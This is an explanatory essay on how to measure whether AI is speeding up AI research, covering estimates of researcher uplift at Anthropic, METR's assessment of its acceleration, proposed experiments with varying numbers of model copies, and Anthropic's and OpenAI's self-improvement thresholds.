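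That inference depends on the extra code being worth writing. The commentary on *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* gave an elasticity of 0.25 between AI-written code and human review. If the same figure applied to code and all other research work, it would imply that Anthropic's staff code about 270 times as fast as before and spend 1.5% of their time on it. Either 0.25 is too low for research as a whole, or much of the new code is worth less than the old code.

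### How much of the new code counts

AI probably helps most with low-stakes code, so Kwa treated low-stakes and high-stakes coding separately. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, the eightfold rise would imply that AI makes low-stakes coding 22.6 times faster and high-stakes coding 2.8 times faster, which gives a researcher uplift of 2.49. Other divisions he considers plausible give 2.33 to 2.66.

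AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's early 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was 1.22 to 2.57 times as long when they could use it. At Kwa's rough central estimate of 1.83, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold, and the uplift falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that longer code explains more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and more than tripled over the next two quarters, though the newer models don't seem to him much wordier than the ones they replaced.

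Some of the new code does new things that hardly matter. For example, Kwa's colleagues have built a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redone a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Kwa's calculation relies on people spending their time sensibly, but they may write such code because it is fun. If so, the way they spend their time no longer shows what the code is worth.

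Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy, and about half of what remains after adjusting for that is nearly worthless, the real increase in output is closer to 2.5 times than to eight. Under a Cobb-Douglas model, that would be an uplift of about 1.6, compared with Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5. Claude checked Kwa's mathematics, but no one else did.

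The average may also hide large differences between people. Anthropic wrote of its "typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, which doesn't show how much the median contributor produced. A few people running many agents could account for much of the rise.

For tasks without uplift, the most important possibility is one that Kwa considers and rejects. AI might speed up low-stakes code enormously and everything else hardly at all. Suppose low-stakes code took a quarter of coding time, and AI made it 29 times faster. If researchers went on dividing their time as before, their total output of code would be

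0.25 × 29 + 0.75 × 1 = 8

times what it was, although seven eighths of their old work went no faster. Kwa finds this implausible because people now write very little code by hand, which suggests that AI helps with important code too. He also cites the uplift of around 2 that people report in surveys, but that is weaker support, since self-reports have been badly wrong before.

Counting finished products avoids some of these problems. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (September 2026) found that AI raised coding activity far more than it raised releases. One would expect this if people still had to decide what to build and whether it was ready, but each release may also contain more code now.

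Even if Kwa is right about researchers, the company as a whole speeds up less than they do. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling the pace of its progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering, with less in research judgement. Kwa thinks both can be true. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes AI R&D only 1.77 times as fast if computing power stays the same, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of about 3.5.

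### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data. According to thezvi, the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, code output and staff surveys. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

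METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends a good deal on which models METR includes and how it analyses them. The table includes figures from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and two earlier estimates from the system cards Anthropic publishes with new models.

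| Estimate | Pace relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5x |
| Anthropic, Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x |
| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9x |
| METR, range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2x, though 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

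Anthropic's figures are less at odds with METR's than they look. The September figure is a minimum, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's result was higher than the Haiku card's because METR included newer, unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a similar gap between public and private figures in August. Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Its private central estimate was just under 2, though it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low.

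METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration today, but stresses that this is very uncertain. It thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

People at Anthropic told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting researchers, and only slightly from AI working on its own. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life".

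Staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, much higher than METR's estimates and double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure came from informal Slack polls, which Infobae reports that METR considered very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into their answers. METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey from earlier in the year for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no.

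### How much work could still have no uplift

Amdahl's law can turn METR's estimate into a rough limit on the share of Anthropic's work that gets no uplift. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI added 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72, which makes the AI-caused multiplier about 1.72.

If the pace of progress is proportional to research labour, AI must have raised labour by a factor of 1.72. Even if AI does everything it helps with instantly, the tasks without uplift can't have taken up more than 1/1.72, or 58%, of people's working time before AI. If the pace instead follows the square root of labour, AI must have raised labour by a factor of 1.72², or about 2.96, and the limit falls to 34%. AI must be helping with more of the work if progress depends less strongly on labour.

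The limits move a lot with the estimate of acceleration, even if AI's share of it stays at 80%.

| Total acceleration | AI-caused multiplier | Most work without uplift, if pace is proportional to labour | Most work without uplift, if pace follows its square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x | 1.32 | 76% | 57% |
| 1.5x | 1.40 | 71% | 51% |
| 1.9x | 1.72 | 58% | 34% |
| 2.8x | 2.44 | 41% | 17% |

The true share of work without uplift is probably well below these limits if people at Anthropic are right that AI mostly assists them, because assisted work still takes time. If AI made every task it helps with three times faster, an overall factor of 1.72 would leave 37% of the work without uplift. If it made those tasks twice as fast, the share would be 16%. With the square root, a threefold speedup would have to reach practically every task.

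Accounting for larger training runs would also lower the limits. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to them, and METR found no sign that training compute was growing faster than before. To speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.72, AI would have to speed up the other two thirds by a factor of about 2.08, which would lower the limits to 48% and 23%. AI was also already helping somewhat before October 2025, so its total contribution must be larger than the acceleration since then.

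The limits could be too low because Amdahl's law assumes that plenty of one kind of work can't make up for a shortage of another. Kwa's formula lets it do so. Under Cobb-Douglas, research could go 1.72 times as fast with no uplift on three quarters of the work, provided that output on the remaining quarter rose about ninefold. Anthropic's code output rose by nearly that much. So the 58% illustrates what METR's estimate would mean under strict assumptions, and is not a measurement of Anthropic's research.

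The calculation also doesn't show which tasks AI speeds up. As with the averages from METR's trials, the same total could come from AI doing 42% of the old work instantly or making every task 1.72 times faster. Distinguishing between these would require figures for separate kinds of work, which METR's public report doesn't give even for the main stages of training.

The staff's twelvefold estimate would imply a very different bottleneck, either a shortage of computing power or the wait for experiments. If every researcher got twelve times as much useful work done, at most about 8% of the old work could be without uplift. For the pace of progress to rise only 1.72 times, it would have to scale with labour to the power of about 0.22, which is within the range Kwa uses in his forecasting model. A more competent AI would then help Anthropic less than one might expect. It is also quite possible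 that the staff are wrong about how productive they are.

METR saw no evidence of serious limits from algorithms, computing power or data in the next twelve months. It isn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic also redacted the details.

### Whether AI caused the acceleration

The best rival explanation is that Anthropic was late to a change that had already sped up a competitor. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when companies introduced reasoning models, which they train with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. The LessWrong user nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's pace of improvement didn't increase until late 2025, when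 it also roughly doubled.

Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. If the same kind of training explains Anthropic's acceleration, AI assistance may have contributed very little to it. In the calculation above, if AI caused 40% of the acceleration instead of 80%, the multiplier would be 1.36, and the limit on work without uplift would rise from 58% to 74%. If AI caused none of it, the pace of progress would put no limit on such work.

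A single change in training would probably raise the index's growth to a new, steady rate. Help from AI should instead make the index keep speeding up, because that help should grow as the models improve. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's report, mentions evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months. That favours METR's explanation, but a few months of data can't show which explanation is right.

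Part of the rise may also be a one-time jump. Anthropic's Mythos models belong to a larger family than its earlier Opus models, and a larger model can score higher even if research hasn't sped up. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fits the data well. If AI is still responsible for 80% of the faster growth, the multiplier would be about 1.5. A jump alone doesn't fit the data, so this analysis lowers METR's estimate but still finds an acceleration.

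The earlier rate may also have been unusually low. METR mentions this possibility, which would help explain why the acceleration is only 1.4x when models from all developers are included. If Anthropic's true earlier rate was a fifth higher than the measured one, the 1.9x acceleration falls to about 1.6x. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would make the 1.4x figure less relevant to Anthropic.

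### Benchmarks and ordinary research work

AECI also favours the sort of work that AI does best. Its tasks have well-defined answers that a program or a language model can grade, and Greenblatt's comparison suggests that AI is far better at such tasks than at ordinary work inside AI companies. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch's, which responds more to progress in advanced mathematics. He prefers Anthropic's index because coding skill matters more for speeding up AI research. But AI could improve rapidly at well-defined coding tasks while hardly improving at choosing a research direction.

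In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks make AI look much more capable than it is in practice. In the data he uses on how people at OpenAI and Google work with AI, the tasks that AI can complete are much shorter than forecasts based on benchmarks imply. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle internally at an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly from June to October than AI 2027's scenario or an extension of METR's time-horizon chart would predict.

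Naam's evidence counts against treating AECI as a measure of how useful models are for real research. It doesn't show that METR's figure for Anthropic is wrong, because Naam had almost no comparable data from that company. A company's models can also improve twice as fast on benchmarks while its agents remain poor at long, messy projects. If researchers get most of their uplift from short tasks, those weaknesses would limit how independently the agents can work more than how fast research progresses.

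### What readers can't check

Anthropic could redact anything non-public from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that readers have to trust its judgement more than they should have to. METR's team disagreed about how to interpret the data, though most who worked on the project settled on roughly a doubling.

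There are other reasons for caution. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. However, thezvi notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. This makes it less likely that METR's expectations biased its findings.

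Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day METR published. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to tell exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the speedup would harm Anthropic commercially and show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

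## Tests that would show AI has begun to help

An experiment on a particular task can show whether AI helps with it, which company-wide figures can't. The definition of no uplift suggests keeping the people and the computing power for experiments the same, changing the number and speed of AI copies, and checking whether the people get more useful work done.

Suppose a company sets up a test using saved training runs that became unstable and failed for known reasons. It gives them to teams of ten researchers who don't know the causes, and randomly gives each researcher in a team 0, 1, 10 or 100 copies of a model. Every team has the same budget of chips for restarting runs, and a diagnosis counts only if the restarted run stays stable. The copies run on separate chips, so using more of them doesn't leave a team with fewer restarts. Researchers can ignore the copies whenever they like.

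### One task at 0, 1, 10 and 100 copies

A diagnosis takes sixteen hours without AI, so a team of ten completes 25 in a forty-hour week. The table shows three patterns the company might find in the number of diagnoses each team completes per week.

| Copies per researcher | Flat | Rising, then flat | Still rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 25 | 31 | 30 |
| 10 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 | 41 | 83 |

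If the line is flat, this model gives no uplift on this task, at least up to a hundred copies. Buying more copies would waste money, and the company should wait for a better model or find a better way to use this one.

If output rises and then levels off at about ten copies per researcher, AI helps, but something else limits the team beyond that point. Researchers may have no time to review more suggestions, the copies may be repeating each other, or the team may have run out of restarts. Imagining experts in place of the copies, as described earlier, helps show whether a more competent model would raise output further.

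If output is still rising at a hundred copies, the team is short of AI labour and can buy more. More copies may not be worth the money, though, because the last 33 diagnoses take ten times as many copies as the first 50 diagnoses.

If output falls as copies are added, the company should repeat the test once researchers have learned when to ignore the AI.

To test whether speed matters, a company can slow the model down by holding back its answers, since it can't easily make its best model ten times faster. If a team does just as well with the delay, it wasn't waiting for the AI. The company can also compare ten copies at full speed with a hundred at a tenth of the speed. Both groups do the same amount of work per hour, so if the ten fast copies help more, the task probably has steps that must be done in order.

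### How a flat line can mislead

The copies may all fail because of the same poor instructions, for example if nobody gives them the logs. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had similarly left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought this was unlikely to have made its models look much weaker than they were. To prevent such mistakes, a company could have a separate group improve the prompts on practice cases before the test begins.

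A small sample can also hide a real gain. If diagnoses occur as independent random events, two teams that each complete 25 could have true rates that differ by a factor of up to 1.74, at 95% confidence. Finding no difference in one week's work is therefore compatible with a large uplift. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 31, the company would need about 300 diagnoses without AI, or about 120 weeks of one researcher's time, plus the same amount of time with AI. To detect a 10% gain, it would need over five times as much researcher time.

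The test may also use too few copies. Suppose each copy has a 0.5% chance of finding the cause, and a perfect checker rejects every wrong answer. Ten copies would find the cause in about 5% of cases and a hundred in about 39%. A company that stopped at ten copies would probably see no gain from adding copies.

A shortage of chips can also hide uplift. If each diagnosis needs one restart and a team has only 25 restarts a week, it can't complete more than 25 diagnoses a week, however good the AI is. The company can check for this by doubling the restarts for two teams, one with no copies of the AI and one with a hundred. If only the team with copies improves, the shortage was hiding the uplift. If both improve equally, chips were scarce but AI still gives no uplift.

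Finally, the team without AI may be the hardest to recruit. METR found in its second developer trial that people hold back the tasks on which they most want AI, which makes the line look flatter than it should.

### The slope of the line

Economists would describe the slope of these lines as an elasticity. In their paper on recursive self-improvement, Cunningham and colleagues define it as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay the same. For an output Y and an input X,

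ε(Y, X) = ∂ log Y ÷ ∂ log X = (∂Y/∂X) × (X/Y)

This differs from the elasticity of substitution in earlier sections, which measures how well one input can replace another.

For one task, the copy test measures ε(R, K), the elasticity of research effort R with respect to K, the computing power that runs AI researchers. Between 10 and 100 copies, the elasticity is zero for the flat line, about 0.01 for the line that levels off and 0.22 for the line that keeps rising. It can't describe the step from no copies to one, because any increase from zero is infinite in percentage terms, so the company also needs a team without AI for comparison. If the first copy helps and the rest add nothing, the elasticity is zero from then on, but AI still gives uplift.

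Cunningham and colleagues are more interested in ε(R, C), the response of research effort to AI capability, C. One way they suggest to estimate it treats the amount of AI labour as

K × C^γ

where γ is between about 0.15 and 0.3 if C is e raised to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. One extra point on the index is then worth as much as 16% to 35% more computing power for running copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so by this formula about 11 to 120 copies of the older model could do the work of one copy of the newer one, if each copy used the same computing power.

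That might be a reasonable average over many tasks, but it can't be right for a task on which the older model gives no uplift, because no number of copies would be enough. A company that estimated γ from tasks both models can do would learn nothing about tasks only one can do.

Cunningham and colleagues want to know ε(R, C) because it helps determine whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their model, that happens if

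return to research × ε(R, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

where A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. They put the return to research at about 1 and ε(C, A) at about 6.5. Each extra point on the index would then have to raise research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. This assumes that AI went from giving no uplift to making Anthropic's engineers four times as productive while scores rose by 16 points, though they think fourfold is very likely too high. The 9% is also an average, and AI may have begun to help only partway through. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight points, the figure would be 19% per point, above the 15% threshold. A twofold gain over those eight points would give 9% again. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising and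 don't rule out that it will soon pass 15%.

### The missing data

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of their research budgets AI companies spend on running AI researchers. If a company spends efficiently, the share of its budget that goes to an input equals that input's elasticity. A company that devotes 22% of its budget for a task to AI copies presumably thinks, perhaps wrongly, that 1% more copies would raise output by about 0.22%.

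OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without the starting share, this growth is weak evidence about elasticity, because it could be a rise from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%.

There is also almost no evidence on ε(R, C). Studies of uplift usually compare people with and without AI, not people with a weaker and a stronger model. Cunningham and colleagues would like a randomised trial that measures how much extra capability helps. They would also like to know how AI performs on real problems in training language models, and how much companies gain by spending more on agents, people or teams of both.

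One proposed test of whether a shortage of chips would cancel the gains is to give teams random amounts of labour and computing power for experiments. Because this is expensive, companies could vary AI labour instead of human labour, which would be close to the copy test. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

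The table shows what managers should answer if researchers and computing power matter equally and doubling both doubles progress.

| How well one can replace the other | Twice the researchers | Twice the computing power | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1x | 1x | 2x |
| Poorly (elasticity of substitution 0.5) | 1.33x | 1.33x | 2x |
| Fairly well (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.41x | 1.41x | 2x |
| Perfectly | 1.5x | 1.5x | 2x |

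Managers could hardly guess accurately enough to tell 1.33 from 1.41. But the survey might still show whether extra researchers would be nearly useless without more chips, which is the case that matters most for a company planning to run millions of copies.

### People alone, people with AI, and AI alone

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has taken over AI research. The most useful one for detecting uplift compares three kinds of team on the same tasks: people alone, people with AI, and AI alone.

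These teams correspond to points on the scale from no uplift to supremacy. Testing people alone and AI alone shows how much of the research each could still do without the other.

| Result | What it shows |
|---|---|
| People with AI do better than people alone | AI has begun to give uplift |
| AI alone produces useful work | Adequacy |
| AI alone does better than people alone | Parity |
| AI alone does as well as people with AI | The task no longer needs people |
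| AI alone does better than people with AI | Supremacy |

Suppose people alone complete 25 diagnoses, people with AI complete 31 and AI alone completes four. A benchmark that tested only the AI would make it look nearly useless, although it gives an uplift of 1.24. If a later model completes 60 diagnoses both alone and with people, the people add nothing to the count. They might still catch rare but serious mistakes, which the count wouldn't show.

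The results depend on who takes part and how they work with the AI. A model may help a new employee a great deal and an expert not at all, so Chan and colleagues want studies to state how skilled their participants are. They also recommend setting rules in advance for how people and AI interact, such as whether a person can redirect the AI or take over part of the task. Such studies are expensive because they need skilled people, and results from different years are hard to compare because the participants differ.

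Some of the other metrics would supply the numbers for the break-even condition, p > v/T. Software that tracks how researchers spend their time could estimate how long they take to do a task by hand (T) and to review AI output (v). Records of how many AI outputs turned out to have defects, and whether anyone had reviewed those outputs, would help estimate the chance of success (p). The tracking software would miss thinking done away from the computer, such as when a researcher works out why a run failed while on a walk, and defects in an analysis may take months to appear.

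Spending is easier to measure but harder to interpret. If computing power takes up a growing share of a company's research budget, AI may be doing more of the work. But the company may also be training larger models, paying more for chips or wasting them.

Chan and colleagues warn that most of their metrics could miss the effect of a single task that still depends on people. If AI goes from doing 90% of the work to 95%, an index of automation barely moves, but the maximum speedup under Amdahl's law doubles. Companies would therefore benefit from testing the remaining tasks separately and repeating the tests with each new model.

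Nobody outside AI companies can currently run these tests. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues found no empirical data on which tasks are likely to stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow progress. They want governments to consider making companies report such information to officials and independent auditors. Existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to measure.

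### Thresholds in company policies

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies call for stronger protections once AI helps enough with AI research. Neither policy is designed to detect when AI begins to help with a task.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a threshold that the company can reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Or the company could observe or expect AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause. That pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

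Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling what researchers get done. Anthropic clarified the distinction in April 2026 because readers could have taken an earlier version of its policy to mean either. The policy gives the example of a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold total gain. Doubling that rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three times their usual rate of progress. By Greenblatt's formula, that would require a serial researcher uplift of about 7.4.

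Even if algorithmic progress triples, some research tasks could have had no uplift. If progress is proportional to research labour, tripling progress takes three times the labour, and by Amdahl's law up to a third of the old work could have gained nothing from AI. If progress grows with the square root of labour, tripling progress takes nine times the labour, and the limit is about 11%.

OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. As Chan and colleagues quote it, a model reaches High for self-improvement when it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. At most, that would be like doubling the staff, which gives a serial uplift of about 1.41 under the square-root rule. The High threshold is therefore much closer to the start of uplift than Anthropic's threshold is. OpenAI's internal poll comparing its newest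 model with a mid-career engineer comes close to testing for High.

OpenAI's Critical threshold is less clear. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the company for referring to a "superhuman research-scientist" without defining how one would differ from today's models, which already beat people at some narrow tasks. The post also points out that outside groups tested GPT-5.5 for biological and cyber risks, but not for self-improvement.

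| Threshold | What it requires | Could some tasks still have no uplift? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | AI could do the work of the whole research staff | No |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | As much help as an engineer for every researcher | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research scientist | Depends on the definition |

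The levels also have different consequences. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a Critical model, it must also sufficiently reduce them during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the company had not yet worked out what Critical safeguards would involve. Anthropic's policy includes comprehensive logs of its AI development and outside review of the risk reports on its models.

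### METR's review and Anthropic's decision

In May 2026, METR published a review of how Anthropic's February risk report dealt with automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed but found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Apart from the weak staff survey, METR mainly objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it.

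A company that only checks whether AI can replace its researchers could miss such an acceleration.

METR relied partly on evidence that wasn't in the report, including its own evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 and the lack of public signs that the model had automated a key field. It recommended larger and better-designed surveys, and measures that would give earlier warning of progress. Anthropic shared planned changes to the report. METR covered these in an updated review and expected the public version to reflect them.

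Deciding when a model had crossed a threshold remained difficult. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic had admitted in a stock-market filing that it hadn't always recognised accelerations immediately.

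On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a further filing that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two judgements are compatible because the policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one. A company can therefore meet the threshold without testing which research tasks still get no uplift.
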